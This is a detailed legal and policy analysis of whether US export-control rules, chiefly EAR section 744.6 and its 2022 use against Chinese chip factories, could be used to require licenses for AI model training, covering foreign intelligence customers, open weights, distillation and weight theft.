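BIS has to meet only a low standard to send a notice. It may do so because an activity "could involve" the types of support that the section describes, without finding that support is likely or that the risk outweighs the value of the work. By contrast, for notices about exports, such as those to foreign military intelligence, BIS has to find "an unacceptable risk" that the item will reach a restricted user. The phrase "could involve" has been in the regulation since at least 2011.

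BIS cannot use a notice to add a new end use. The activity has to be one that could involve support for one of the five entries. A notice about attacks on power grids would therefore need a link to foreign military intelligence. A notice about nerve agents would concern a listed end use, though the developer could still object that no one was making any, or that the entry does not cover a weapon made in the United States.

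The notice binds as soon as the person receives it. If goods are already in transit, the EAR forbid the shipper to proceed further without a license. BIS wrote no equivalent provision for a half-finished service. But any work after the notice would be unlicensed support, so a developer in the fifth week of a training run would presumably have to pause it. If the developer finished the run before contesting the notice, it would do so at its own risk.

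Under the section, a US person who has knowledge needs a license even if BIS never sends a notice.

### How BIS judges an application

A company that needs a license applies to BIS, usually through its electronic system. BIS puts the average time to complete an application at 42.5 minutes, though one of this kind seems likely to take longer. Other departments can also review the application. If they disagree, it can go to an Operating Committee chaired by Commerce, on which State, Defense and Energy have votes.

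BIS applies ECRA's "material contribution" test to license applications under the four weapons entries. It applies a presumption of denial to those involving military intelligence, which an applicant can in principle overcome. The EAR's license exceptions, which spare many exporters from applying, are not available for the weapons entries.

These standards suit foreign weapons projects, where the government nearly always wants to deny a license, but they are a poor fit for training runs. Suppose BIS required a license to train a model because the model could help with chemical weapons. If BIS then concluded that the training would make a material contribution to such weapons, the section would require it to deny the license, even if the model were also valuable for medicine.

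BIS can send a notice because an activity *could* involve support, but it has to deny a license only if the support *would* make a material contribution. A developer might persuade BIS that its filters and security measures keep the contribution below that level, and BIS might make those measures conditions of the license. Section 744.6 could then work as a crude licensing system for safety, but BIS would have to improvise, because the section provides no method for measuring what a general-purpose model contributes to a weapon.

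### Penalties and enforcement

A violation can bring civil or criminal penalties. ECRA caps civil fines at $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also revoke licenses and ban violators from exporting. BIS restated these powers in *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), which also revised how companies report their own violations. The $300,000 limit rises with inflation, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporter Penalized for Shipments to Restricted Chinese Entity* gives it as $364,992.

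A fine of that size is trivial for a frontier developer, but the alternative, twice the transaction's value, could be enormous. It is unclear what would count as the transaction when a company trains a model for itself and sells nothing. BIS might try to use the cost of the training run.

Criminal penalties are a stronger deterrent. According to Lawfare, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million, or both. These penalties apply to individuals as well as companies, so few engineers would continue a training run after a notice from BIS just because a lawyer thought the notice was invalid.

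Lawfare also describes civil liability under the EAR as strict, meaning that a violator is liable even if it did not intend to break the law. This has less effect under the services clause, where knowledge is part of the violation itself, so the bookkeeper who doesn't know about the missiles has not violated anything. Strict liability matters more after a notice, when a company that misreads the letter and continues in good faith could still have to pay a penalty.

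BIS appears to have brought no public enforcement case under section 744.6. The *FY2025 BIS Annual Report* highlights two 2026 actions, both about goods: a $252 million penalty on Applied Materials for exporting chipmaking equipment to a company on a US blacklist, and the indictment of three Super Micro executives in what BIS calls the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever.

Payne and Sivakumar, lawyers who follow the chip industry, write in *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that BIS increasingly looks at support from US persons as well as at shipments. But their main example, the Applied Materials settlement, concerned exports of equipment.

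The lack of cases means that judges have apparently never had to decide what "may assist or benefit" covers, or whether "any country" includes the United States. The section can still have an effect, because companies may obey it or quietly stop work when BIS contacts them, and an individual notice need not become public.

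## How the power was used against Chinese chip factories in 2022

BIS's best-known notice under section 744.6 concerns China's chip industry. On October 7, 2022, the agency released a rule that restricted exports to China of advanced chips, chipmaking machines and parts for supercomputers. In a short amendment in the same rule, BIS (2022) informed US persons everywhere that, from October 12, they would need a license to give certain kinds of help to advanced chip factories in China, even if the help involved no American product.

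None of the five entries in section 744.6 mentions chips, and BIS acknowledged that the machines also make chips for communications, health care and transportation. BIS therefore had to base its argument on how the chips might later be used. Anyone who wants to use ECRA against a training run would need a similar argument, since the entries don't mention AI models either.

### What needed a license

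The notice covered shipping or transferring an item to or within China, facilitating such a shipment, and servicing an item there. It applied only to items not subject to the EAR, such as a Japanese etching machine with no American parts or technology. A new export rule, section 744.23, dealt with items that are subject to the EAR.

A US person needed a license for any of this conduct in three situations:

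- He knew that the item would help develop or produce chips at a Chinese factory that makes advanced ones.
- The item was chipmaking equipment, or a material, software or technology on the same part of the Commerce Control List, and he knew it was for a chip factory in China but did not know how advanced the factory was.
- The item met the description of certain especially sensitive chipmaking tools, or of software or technology for them. In this situation it did not matter who would use the item or for what.

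BIS defined an advanced factory by the chips it makes, and any one of three thresholds was enough:

- *Logic chips*, which do calculations, if their transistors are "non-planar" (built upward from the chip's surface instead of lying flat on it) or if the factory makes them with a process of the 16/14-nanometer generation or smaller.
- *NAND chips*, which store data in phones and solid-state drives, if they have 128 layers or more.
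- *DRAM chips*, a computer's working memory, if the process has a half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less. Half-pitch is half the distance between repeated features on the chip.

In the second situation, an American who services a listed machine in a Chinese chip factory needs a license because he does not know what the factory makes. This reverses the ordinary knowledge rule, under which the bookkeeper in Chicago needed no license as long as she did not know about the missiles.

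In its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), BIS counted each building as a separate factory. If an advanced production line and an older one shared a building, the notice covered work on both. If they were in separate buildings on the same campus, an American could keep servicing the older line, provided he had carefully checked that his work was only for that line.

No license exceptions were available. BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial, unless the factory's owner was headquartered in the United States or an allied country. It would judge applications for those factories case by case, considering the level of technology, the customers and the company's compliance plans.

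This standard is more flexible than the material-contribution test for the weapons entries. BIS could presumably write a separate standard for training runs too.

BIS estimated that the whole rule would bring in only 1,700 more applications a year, and attributed five of them to the first of the three situations. It had no proper form for applications about U.S. persons' activities, so it told applicants to choose "reexport" in its electronic system and type "U.S. person activity" in another field.

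### From a chip factory to a weapon

BIS connected the factories to the entries on weapons. Elsewhere in the rule it discussed intelligence collection, electronic warfare and surveillance at length, but the notice itself refers only to end uses related to weapons of mass destruction, a group in which BIS included missiles. Its reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. Machines, parts and repairs help a Chinese factory make advanced chips.
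2. Advanced chips are faster and more efficient, and they make supercomputers and advanced AI possible.
3. Weapons designers use that computing power to model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles. Some chips also go into weapons directly.
4. The Chinese government has a strategy, "military-civil fusion," of removing the barriers between its commercial and military sectors. Chips from a commercial factory may therefore reach a weapons program, and an outsider will find it hard to tell whether they do.
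5. Helping the factory therefore "could involve" support for a nuclear weapon or a missile.

The first two links are hardly controversial. For the third, BIS pointed to Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, two supercomputers built by China's National University of Defense Technology. The US government had said in 2015 that it believed China was using them in "nuclear explosive activities." BIS also quoted a US intelligence forecast from 2021 that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. So China had a growing nuclear weapons program, and it probably used supercomputers in that program.

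But the university had built those supercomputers with American-origin processors. They are good evidence that computing power helps nuclear weapons designers, and much weaker evidence that repairing a machine at a commercial memory factory helps them. BIS partly addressed this gap by noting that it had already blacklisted Chinese chip developers, such as Phytium, over their links to military programs.

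The fourth link is the weakest, because the existence of a national strategy of military-civil fusion doesn't show how many chips from a given factory end up with the military. BIS answered that the strategy hides this information. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it also means that a lack of evidence about a factory could never count in the factory's favor.

As a made-up example, suppose a repair has a one in two chance of letting a factory make advanced chips it could not have made otherwise. If it does, suppose there is a one in five chance that some of those chips go to a military customer, and then a one in five chance that this customer uses them for nuclear weapons or missiles. The chance that the repair helps such a weapon would be one in 50.

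An engineer who accepts these numbers does not "know" that he is supporting a weapon, because 2 percent is far below a high probability, so the general prohibition would not stop him. But it is natural to say that his repair *could* involve support for a weapon, which is all BIS needs to issue a notice.

BIS was open about this purpose, explaining that its existing controls generally applied only to people who knew what they were contributing to, and that military-civil fusion had made that harder to know. After the notice, the controls could apply to the engineer because of what they knew about the factory, even if they knew nothing about any weapon.

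BIS also did not have to prove anything about an individual factory. The notice names no factories, and it would have covered one that had never sold a chip to the Chinese military. Companies later asked BIS for a list of the factories that concerned it, which they said would save them untold hours of research. BIS replied that it would add companies to its blacklist as it identified them, but that exporters would still have to investigate the rest.

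BIS issued the notice without first asking for comments, since ECRA exempts its rules from the usual requirement to do so. BIS invited comments afterward and later extended the deadline to January 31, 2023.

### How BIS narrowed the notice

On October 28, sixteen days after the notice took effect, BIS explained that it covered people who authorize a shipment, deliver it, or service the equipment. Clerical staff who arrange shipments or prepare financial documents did not need a license, unless there was evidence that they knew of a violation. BIS also did not require a license for people whose development or production work was not directly related to supplying or servicing a specific item.

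The notice therefore probably did not cover an American who designed chips for a Chinese company but never approved a purchase or repaired a machine. Many people had understood it more broadly. Tom's Hardware's *China's Top Chip Toolmaker Directs U.S. Engineers to Suspend Work* said the rule prohibited US citizens from working in China's chip production sector, which overstated even the original text. BIS added that its explanation did not limit the general prohibition, under which employment can still count as support if the employee knows about a weapon.

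ArentFox Schiff's *Just the Facts* says it would have been useful to know on October 7, or at least on October 12, that clerical staff were excluded. The criticism was fair, because companies had been making decisions about their American staff in the meantime.

BIS extended the notice to Macau in January 2023 and revised it more thoroughly that October, after receiving 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule. The most important change in BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) was an exclusion for individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country. The exclusion does not apply if a company from China or another country under a US arms embargo owns a majority of the employer.

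From October 12, 2022, an American engineer needed a license to repair Dutch machines in an advanced Chinese factory, even if the machines were not subject to the EAR. A revision that took effect on November 17, 2023 excluded engineers who worked for the Dutch manufacturer from this requirement. An engineer who left the manufacturer to join the factory's own maintenance team would need a license to repair the same machines. The exclusion covers only individuals, so an American company would still need a license to do the repairs.

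BIS also excluded packaging and testing that do not make a chip more advanced, and servicing listed tools in factories that make only older chips. It left out sites that only design chips, because many of them work on consumer products such as phones. But it replaced "fabricates" with the broader word "production" so that the notice would cover some late-stage engineering and early-stage manufacturing outside the main factory floor.

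Some commenters asked what "facilitating" meant. BIS defined it as making a shipment easier by helping to bring it about, and said that legal advice did not count. If an executive claimed not to have known about a shipment, BIS would look at what he "knew or should have known." That standard sounds stricter than the EAR's definition of knowledge, and close to the reasonable-person test that BIS proposed in 2004 but never adopted.

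In the same revision, BIS extended the notice from China and Macau to every country under a US arms embargo, including Afghanistan, Belarus, Iraq, Russia and Venezuela, partly to see more clearly where chipmaking equipment goes. The extension fits the original reasoning poorly, because military-civil fusion is a Chinese strategy. But it probably made little difference in practice, since Afghanistan, for example, has no advanced chip factories for Americans to service.

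The notice was still in force in August 2026, and its eCFR text still includes the words "could involve." Its provisions on factories now apply only where the factory's owner or ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. They therefore don't cover an advanced factory in China that belongs to a Korean company, although the provision on especially sensitive tools still applies whoever the user is. BIS has also moved its October 2022 explanation into the regulation.

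The license policy has become stricter in one respect. In 2023, BIS promised to presume approval of a license application if the factory could get an equivalent item that the EAR did not cover. By 2026, it would consider such applications only case by case.

### Americans in the Chinese chip industry

Many senior people in China's chip industry had trained in the United States. Cao reported in *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle* that several top executives at the affected companies had worked in the American chip industry and become US citizens before returning to China. Gordon (2022) wrote in *Fortune* that the rule could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives and might force them to choose between their citizenship and their jobs. At least four executives at Piotech, a Chinese chip company, were US citizens, according to Pandaily's *Chinese-American Executives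 of Chinese Semiconductor Makers Face Challenges Amid Restrictions from U.S*.

Employers reacted within days. Tom's Hardware reported that Naura, a large Chinese toolmaker, told its American engineers to stop work. According to Mezha.Media, the Dutch toolmaker ASML also suspended its American employees. Asia Times relayed a Taiwanese report that American engineers from KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron had begun leaving Chinese factories. The market research firm IDTechEx, writing in Semiconductor Digest, described mass withdrawals.

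The notice cannot have caused all of this. KLA and Lam Research are American companies, and much of their equipment is subject to the EAR, so the separate restriction on exports to advanced Chinese factories, which took effect five days before the notice, already gave them a good reason to bring their engineers home.

The case of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main producer of NAND chips, is similarly mixed. Fudzilla's *Yangtze Memory Technologies forces US employees to leave* relayed a report that the company had asked its American staff to leave. Its longtime chief executive, Simon Yang, who held a US passport, stepped down just before BIS announced the rule, so his departure can't have been a response to the announcement. Two people attributed it to growing pressure from Washington.

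Gerald Yin, a naturalized US citizen, founded the Shanghai toolmaker Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC) in 2004. Executives at a toolmaker are especially exposed, because approving the sale of a Chinese machine to an advanced Chinese factory counts as authorizing a shipment. At first AMEC said its business was "operating as normal," the South China Morning Post reported. Some months later three directors left its board. Two of them were US citizens, who cited "personal reasons," according to Zhang's *Tech war*.

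Two American executives at AMEC also gave up their positions. Tom's Hardware's *Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements* says they resigned. South China Morning Post's *China’s top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside*, apparently about the same event, suggests that they moved to other positions. AMEC's list of core technical personnel shrank from nine to seven. The company told investors it expected no significant harm to its research or operations, though it would have had reasons to say this in any case.

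Few departures are documented compared with the hundreds of people who may have been at risk, and nobody seems to have published a reliable total. The number of Americans who gave up their citizenship to keep their jobs is even harder to know, because companies announce resignations more often than changes of nationality.

The presumption of denial helps explain BIS's estimate of five applications a year, because it gave a company little reason to apply and a good reason to replace the American with someone else. BIS accepted this way of complying, telling US persons at multinational companies that they could exclude themselves from restricted work. It also acknowledged that companies may have stopped activities that the 2022 rule did not restrict, and expressed regret.

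### Weapons control or industrial policy?

The main objection to the notice is that BIS took a power meant for weapons and used it to hold back a rival's industry. Law firms noticed the change at once. Morgan Lewis' *Sweeping US Export Controls on Semiconductor, Supercomputer Manufacturing in China* (2022) compared the effect to that of sanctions. K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022) told clients that the restriction on US persons had formerly applied only to activities related to weapons of mass destruction. This was not quite right, since BIS had extended the restriction to military intelligence in 2021, and the chip notice was also formally about weapons of mass destruction. But the error shows that experienced lawyers did not see servicing a chip factory as weapons work.

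Remarks by US officials also support the objection. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS, briefed companies on the rule in October 2022. She said the United States had to stop settling for a relative advantage in technologies such as advanced chips and seek "as large of a lead as possible" (Kendler 2022, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). That goal applies to a whole industry and would make sense even if China had no nuclear weapons. China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony."

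One commenter argued to BIS that allied governments have had similar powers over their own citizens for decades, but none had told those citizens that helping an advanced chip factory in China could in itself support weapons of mass destruction. BIS replied by pointing to the new exclusion for employees of American and allied companies, and did not defend the inference.

BIS defended the rule as a whole by arguing that it had been careful. It compared its approach to a scalpel, and Kendler told companies that the agency had limited the measures to the chips, equipment and activities of greatest concern. When a commenter objected that NAND memory is for sale everywhere, BIS answered that it had chosen a threshold of 128 layers to separate the chips of concern from those that anyone can easily buy. It also stressed military uses of AI, such as faster planning and better jamming of enemy signals.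 These are serious concerns, but most of them are about conventional war, and the notice does not rely on any entry that covers it.

The objection is right about the government's aims but less convincing as a legal argument, because an agency can have an economic motive for a rule and still act within its powers if the link to weapons is real. Advanced computing does help people design nuclear weapons, and BIS had some evidence that China used it for that purpose.

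The exclusion for employees of allied companies is harder to defend. A repaired machine makes the same chips whether a Dutch or a Chinese company pays the engineer. BIS explained that allied governments had their own controls or might introduce them, and that it did not want to discourage companies from hiring Americans. These are good reasons in a policy about competition and alliances, but they would be strange reasons for letting someone help a nuclear weapons program. By contrast, leaving out factories with Korean or American owners fits the theory about weapons, because such owners are presumably less likely to pass chips to the Chinese military.

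In December 2022, two months after the notice, Congress extended ECRA to cover support for foreign militaries in general. This power would have given BIS a stronger legal basis and a shorter chain of reasoning, but BIS has not rewritten the notice to use it.

No court appears to have ruled on the notice, and perhaps nobody sued. The companies that could best afford a lawsuit had other options, since BIS gave some multinationals temporary permission to continue their work in China and later exempted employees of companies from allied countries. Toolmakers also depend on BIS to license their other business, which may have discouraged them from suing. For an individual executive at a Chinese company, resigning was probably cheaper and safer than a lawsuit.

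### The foreign end of the chain

The notice is a strong precedent for controlling a general-purpose technology without proof that anyone is using it for a weapon. BIS relied on technical thresholds, such as the number of layers in a memory chip, instead of evidence about each factory. It could similarly require a license for AI training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power.

The notice also covers some conduct inside the United States. An executive in California needs a license to approve the shipment of a Japanese machine from a warehouse in Malaysia to an advanced factory in Wuhan, even though neither she nor the machine crosses the American border.

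However, the delivery she approves goes to China. Every version of the notice has covered only conduct that involves supplying an item to, or servicing one in, a foreign country that BIS had named. BIS has never had to explain how its inference from chips to weapons would work if the factory were in Texas and its products stayed there. That inference took many steps, but it could end at an existing foreign program because China already had nuclear weapons and missiles. For AI training inside the United States, BIS would have to identify such a program or persuade a court that it doesn't need one.

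## When training helps a foreign military or intelligence service

A foreign spy agency is easier to identify than a secret weapons program, and BIS names several in its rules. The fifth entry in section 744.6 prohibits US persons from supporting a "military-intelligence end use" or "military-intelligence end user" in certain countries without a license. These agencies could use a frontier model to translate intercepted messages or find flaws in software, for example.

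In May 2025, BIS told companies that helping to train an AI model can require a license under this entry. It did not settle how closely the training must be connected to the foreign agency.

### Who counts as a military-intelligence end user

Section 744.6 takes its definitions from an export rule, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. A *military-intelligence end user* is any intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed services or national guard. The export rule names six countries, including China and Russia. It also covers countries that the United States embargoes or designates as supporters of terrorism, which in mid-2026 were Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

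BIS names one or two agencies for each country, including the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department, Russia's GRU and North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau. These are only examples, so a Chinese naval reconnaissance unit that BIS has never mentioned also counts. A tank factory does not count, nor does a civilian spy agency such as China's Ministry of State Security.

A *military-intelligence end use* covers only developing, producing, operating, maintaining or repairing a military item, or building something into one, when the item is meant to support a military-intelligence organization. Putting a model into a reconnaissance drone would qualify, but using it to summarize stolen emails on an office computer probably would not. The distinction rarely matters, because the agency that reads the summaries is an end *user*, and supporting an end user is enough by itself to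 trigger the rule.

The export rule covers these agencies "wherever located," while the entry for US persons covers only those "in" the listed countries. An American who helps a GRU office in Vienna might therefore be able to argue that the entry doesn't apply, unless the work also benefits headquarters in Moscow, as it usually would.

### What BIS said about training in 2025

On May 13, 2025, the day it announced it was abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published a two-page statement about training. In the *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS said it had determined that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence and weapons uses in China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

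BIS then described three kinds of conduct that may need a license. Two involve moving advanced chips or changing who uses them. Under the third, which does not require any shipment, a US person may need a license to provide support, or to perform "any contract, service, or employment," if she knows it will be used for, or may assist, training a model for a party headquartered in one of those countries.

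BIS's statement covers all three kinds of conduct only when there is also knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An American engineer who helps a Shanghai company train a shopping assistant knows who the training is for but knows of no such use. Nothing in the statement suggests that she needs a license.

In the statement, BIS treats training as something a person can support. Section 744.6 does not mention training, and the support it forbids has to assist or benefit an end use or end user. BIS connects the two by treating help with training as help for whoever will use the finished model. This is reasonable, since someone who helps build a drone for the GRU is supporting the GRU before the drone flies. It also means that a person can provide the support weeks before there is a model to export, whether the training happens in Texas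 or Shanghai.

BIS defined training in the ordinary way and set no minimum amount of computing power, so a small model trained in an afternoon could qualify.

BIS has accepted that it can regulate training even if no one transfers the model's weights, which gives some support to people who want it to control training inside the United States. But in each of BIS's three examples, someone trains the model "for or on behalf of" a party headquartered in a listed country.

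The statement is also only guidance. BIS called it an update to earlier advisory opinions and did not amend the regulation, which covers a different set of countries. The statement covers parties headquartered in Iraq because Iraq is under a US arms embargo, but the regulation's military-intelligence entry does not list Iraq. BIS therefore could not use that entry to penalize an American for training a model for Iraqi military intelligence. Cambodia is the reverse case, covered by the entry but not by the statement. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes that BIS took Cambodia out of the arms-embargoed group in February 2026. The eCFR still listed Cambodia in section 744.6 that August.

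### The wider rules BIS proposed in 2024

The current regulation uses only part of the power over foreign services that ECRA has given BIS since December 2022. In July 2024 BIS proposed to use most of the rest. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) would have replaced the military-intelligence entry with three others:

- *Military end users*, meaning the armed forces of Macau and of countries under a US arms embargo, along with mercenaries and paramilitary groups that do similar work.
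- *Military production*, such as helping an electronics company develop chips that one of those countries' armed forces has ordered.
- *Intelligence end users*, whether military or civilian, in 45 countries. The list includes China and Russia, but also Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, whose hiring of American hackers had helped to prompt the 2022 amendment.

The entry on intelligence would matter most for AI. BIS defined an intelligence end user to include private entities that perform functions such as analysis and surveillance for a government intelligence organization. A Chinese AI company that sorted intercepted messages for a spy agency would be an intelligence end user. BIS also listed ordinary information technology services among the kinds of help that would need a license, and renting out computing power seems to qualify.

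A companion BIS proposal (2024) would have controlled support for foreign security services and added two entries on facial recognition to the Commerce Control List. At the same time, the State Department proposed changing its rules on defense services to control certain help with foreign intelligence activities, even if no defense article was involved. If the State Department adopts that change, it will license some of the work that BIS might otherwise regulate.

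BIS took comments until September 27, 2024, and has apparently finished neither of its proposals. *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of a government agenda, lists August 2025 as the target for the rule on military and intelligence users. The firm's 2026 summary, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, still lists it as a *proposed* rule that Commerce expects to issue within a year, so BIS may intend to propose it again rather than complete it. The 2026 summary has no entry for support to foreign security services.

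Part of the delay may be unrelated to the merits. Miller & Chevalier describe BIS as relatively inactive from the start of 2025 to mid-2026, and mention staff turnover and a long government shutdown. BIS could still move quickly, since it does not have to ask for comments first. Until it acts, the entry on military intelligence is the binding one.

### A cloud company that trains a model for a Chinese firm

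Suppose a cloud company in Texas rents chips to a Chinese AI firm and its engineers run the firm's training. Chinese firms want this kind of service. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing access would lengthen the time between its major releases from the usual six months to a year or more.

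Renting out chips and running the training are both services, so section 744.6 covers them only if the cloud company "knows" the model will go to a military-intelligence end user, which means being aware of a high probability that it will. A commercial firm is not a military-intelligence end user just because it is Chinese.

Press reports can make this hard to judge. In June 2026, Collins reported in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* that the White House had held back from the blacklisting to avoid escalating tensions with China. A cloud company that read this would have good reason to question DeepSeek before accepting it as a customer. But it would not yet know that a particular model was for military intelligence, since a firm can sell one model to the army and train the next for phones.

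BIS would probably take a strict view of what the company should have noticed. In July 2025 it brought a case against Cadence, a maker of chip design software, over exports to an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which had built the Tianhe supercomputers. Miller & Chevalier write that BIS accused Cadence of having "reason to know" who the customer was and of being aware of circumstances that should have led it to check further. Cadence pleaded guilty to related criminal charges, and the combined penalties and forfeitures totaled $140 million. The case is an imperfect guide to cloud services because it concerned exports and Cadence did not contest BIS's standard at trial.

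The November 2026 rule on remote access avoids most of this problem for data centers abroad. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered and does not mention the model's purpose. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes BIS as saying it aims to make it harder for such companies to train advanced models on American chips.

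But BIS aimed that rule at data centers in third countries. If the chips stay in Texas, BIS may have to rely on the activity control, which has a harder test, until the cloud company exports the finished weights by sending them to China.

### A developer that will sell its model to a foreign army

Suppose an American developer signs a contract to train a model for the artillery branch of the Chinese army. Section 744.6 does not cover the training, because the relevant entry is limited to military *intelligence*. This is true even though the foreign connection is closer than in the cloud case, since the developer knows that its customer is a military force. If the buyer were the army's reconnaissance bureau, the same work would need a license from the first day, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial.

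The regulation has this gap, but the statute covers any foreign army, including Britain's. BIS's 2024 proposal would have closed the gap for the armies of arms-embargoed countries.

Other rules might still block the deal. Delivering the model to China would be an export, but in 2024 BIS described its existing rule on exports to military end users as covering only specified items and six countries. The developer may be providing a defense service if it adapts the model to a weapon. The State Department licenses defense services, and section 744.6 does not apply to them.

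A developer that trains its model first and looks for buyers afterward is in a better legal position, even if it is willing to sell to a foreign intelligence agency, because hoping for a customer does not amount to being aware of a high probability that there will be one.

### A developer that plans to publish the weights

When a developer posts a model's weights online, the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, can download them. If the model is good, the developer can be nearly certain that somebody in a listed agency will. Read literally, section 744.6 covers the training, because the engineers know that their employment "may assist or benefit" an end user. The same reading would require a license to write a good Russian-English dictionary, since somebody in a listed agency would almost certainly use that too.

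BIS reads the section more narrowly than its text. In its 2024 proposal, BIS described a "longstanding policy" that the controls on US persons do not apply to activities relating to items outside the EAR, such as published software and the results of fundamental research. The text has such an exemption only for the notice on chip factories, so the policy gives open developers and basic researchers a better defense than the text does. BIS proposed to write the policy into the definition of support.

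The case therefore depends on whether the model counts as "published." During training the weights are still unpublished and subject to the EAR, so BIS could argue that the exclusion begins only when the developer posts them. The developer could answer that foreign agencies will get only the published version, so any benefit to them comes from something BIS has chosen not to regulate. That answer seems right if the developer intends to publish. If it changes its mind and keeps the weights private, foreign agencies lose most of the expected benefit.

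The result is strange as security policy, because an American developer can give a model to every intelligence agency in the world without a license under this section but needs one to train the same model for the GRU alone. BIS could abandon the policy, which is not in the regulation, but it would have to explain why a practice it had called longstanding was wrong.

### A developer that expects foreign agencies to copy its model

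A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without getting its weights by sending it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. In a joint advisory that Stan covered in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI as firms that do this. The agencies described the copying as industrial in scale and said it dates back to late 2024, so an American developer that sells access to its models can hardly claim not to know about it.

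But all six are companies, so BIS would have to show a further link to a military-intelligence agency. The developer might instead expect Chinese military intelligence to do the copying itself, through accounts in false names. Answering queries from those accounts is a service to an end user. If the developer knows which accounts they are, it has to close them or get a license.

More often the company will know only that a few accounts among millions are probably false. An email company knows the same about its customers, and nobody thinks it needs a BIS license to operate.

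The agency benefits directly from the developer's service of answering its questions, and only indirectly from the training. The developer provides that service after training and can stop without changing the model. BIS's May 2025 statement does cover training, but only where someone trains a model for or on behalf of a foreign party. A developer does not train its model on behalf of people who copy it against its wishes. Section 744.6 therefore covers knowingly answering the agency's questions, but probably not training the model.

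The government's conduct fits this reading, though that may be weak evidence. The three agencies treated American models as targets. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by October 2026 the government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it. Meanwhile, companies were defending themselves. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

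### A developer that knows its weights will probably be stolen

Suppose a developer is training a model when the FBI warns it that the GRU has broken into one of its suppliers and will probably steal the model's weights. The developer improves its security somewhat and continues training. Is it supporting the GRU by continuing?

There is a serious argument that section 744.6 covers a developer who trains a model knowing that the GRU will probably steal it. The section applies to what a person knowingly does, whatever her motives. A bookkeeper in Chicago needs a license to do a missile factory's payroll even if she opposes the factory's work. A specific warning from the FBI could make the developer aware of a high probability of theft, and the developer could not avoid that knowledge by refusing to read the warning. The clause also covers work that "may assist or benefit" an end user, without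 requiring the person to agree to help, and the GRU gets the same weights whether it buys or steals them.

BIS can already base a notice about exports to military intelligence agencies on a risk of "diversion" to one of them, even if the stated buyer is innocent. It would probably want the same protection for weights.

But BIS wrote "diversion" into the export rule and left it out of section 744.6, which suggests that the activity control does not cover diversion. The export rule also applies only when a company exports, reexports or transfers something, and a developer that keeps its weights on its own servers has done none of these.

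The ordinary meaning of "support" is a bigger obstacle, because a person does not support a thief by owning something worth stealing. BIS's list of examples ends with the words "in furtherance of." If that phrase applies to the whole list, BIS was thinking of dealings that advance the end user's project. The sentence is badly drafted, so the phrase may apply only to the last example, "conducting negotiations," but neither reading describes the victim of a theft very well.

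If research counted as support whenever theft was foreseeable, the consequences would also be hard to accept. Makers of chips, jet engines and medicines know that foreign spies want their work, and some must have had specific warnings. These companies would need a license to continue their research, and BIS would review their applications with a presumption of denial. BIS would have to stop more American research as a country's spies became more capable.

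ECRA adds a smaller limit by covering only activities "relating to specific" foreign services. A warning that names the GRU may meet this requirement, but a general warning that "state actors" are interested in frontier models probably does not.

Some careless conduct could still count as support. An engineer who knows that the GRU copies a certain server every night and keeps saving the weights there is hard to distinguish from someone who hands them over. But her support consists of saving the weights on that server, so she can end it by saving them elsewhere and continue the training.

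The objections are stronger than the argument, and there is perhaps a one-in-five chance that the current wording covers training just because theft is foreseeable. BIS could strengthen its case by sending the developer an "is informed" notice, which would settle any dispute about what the developer knew. The notice would still have to concern an activity that could involve one of the "types of" support in the definition, so the developer could still argue that being a victim of theft is not one of them.

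### The domestic training case

In the domestic training case, the developer has no foreign customer, no plan to publish, no outside users and no warning about a thief. The military-intelligence entry does not cover this case because the training benefits no *end user*. Adopting the 2024 proposals would not change this, since the new entries would also apply only to support for a foreign army or intelligence agency. The ECRA provision on military and intelligence services has the same limit because it covers only "foreign" ones.

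BIS could argue that any frontier model is worth stealing and that some agency is bound to try. This is the theft argument with less evidence, because BIS would not have identified an agency or shown a high probability that the attempt would succeed. BIS would have a stronger argument under the entry for chemical and biological weapons, which does not include the word "foreign" in either ECRA or section 744.6.

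## Could training at home count as support for weapons?

In 2024, Bullock and colleagues wrote for the Institute for Law & AI that BIS could in theory use the EAR to license activities related to creating AI models, as well as spreading them. Of the tools they described, section 744.6 fits training best, and they called its definition of support extremely broad.

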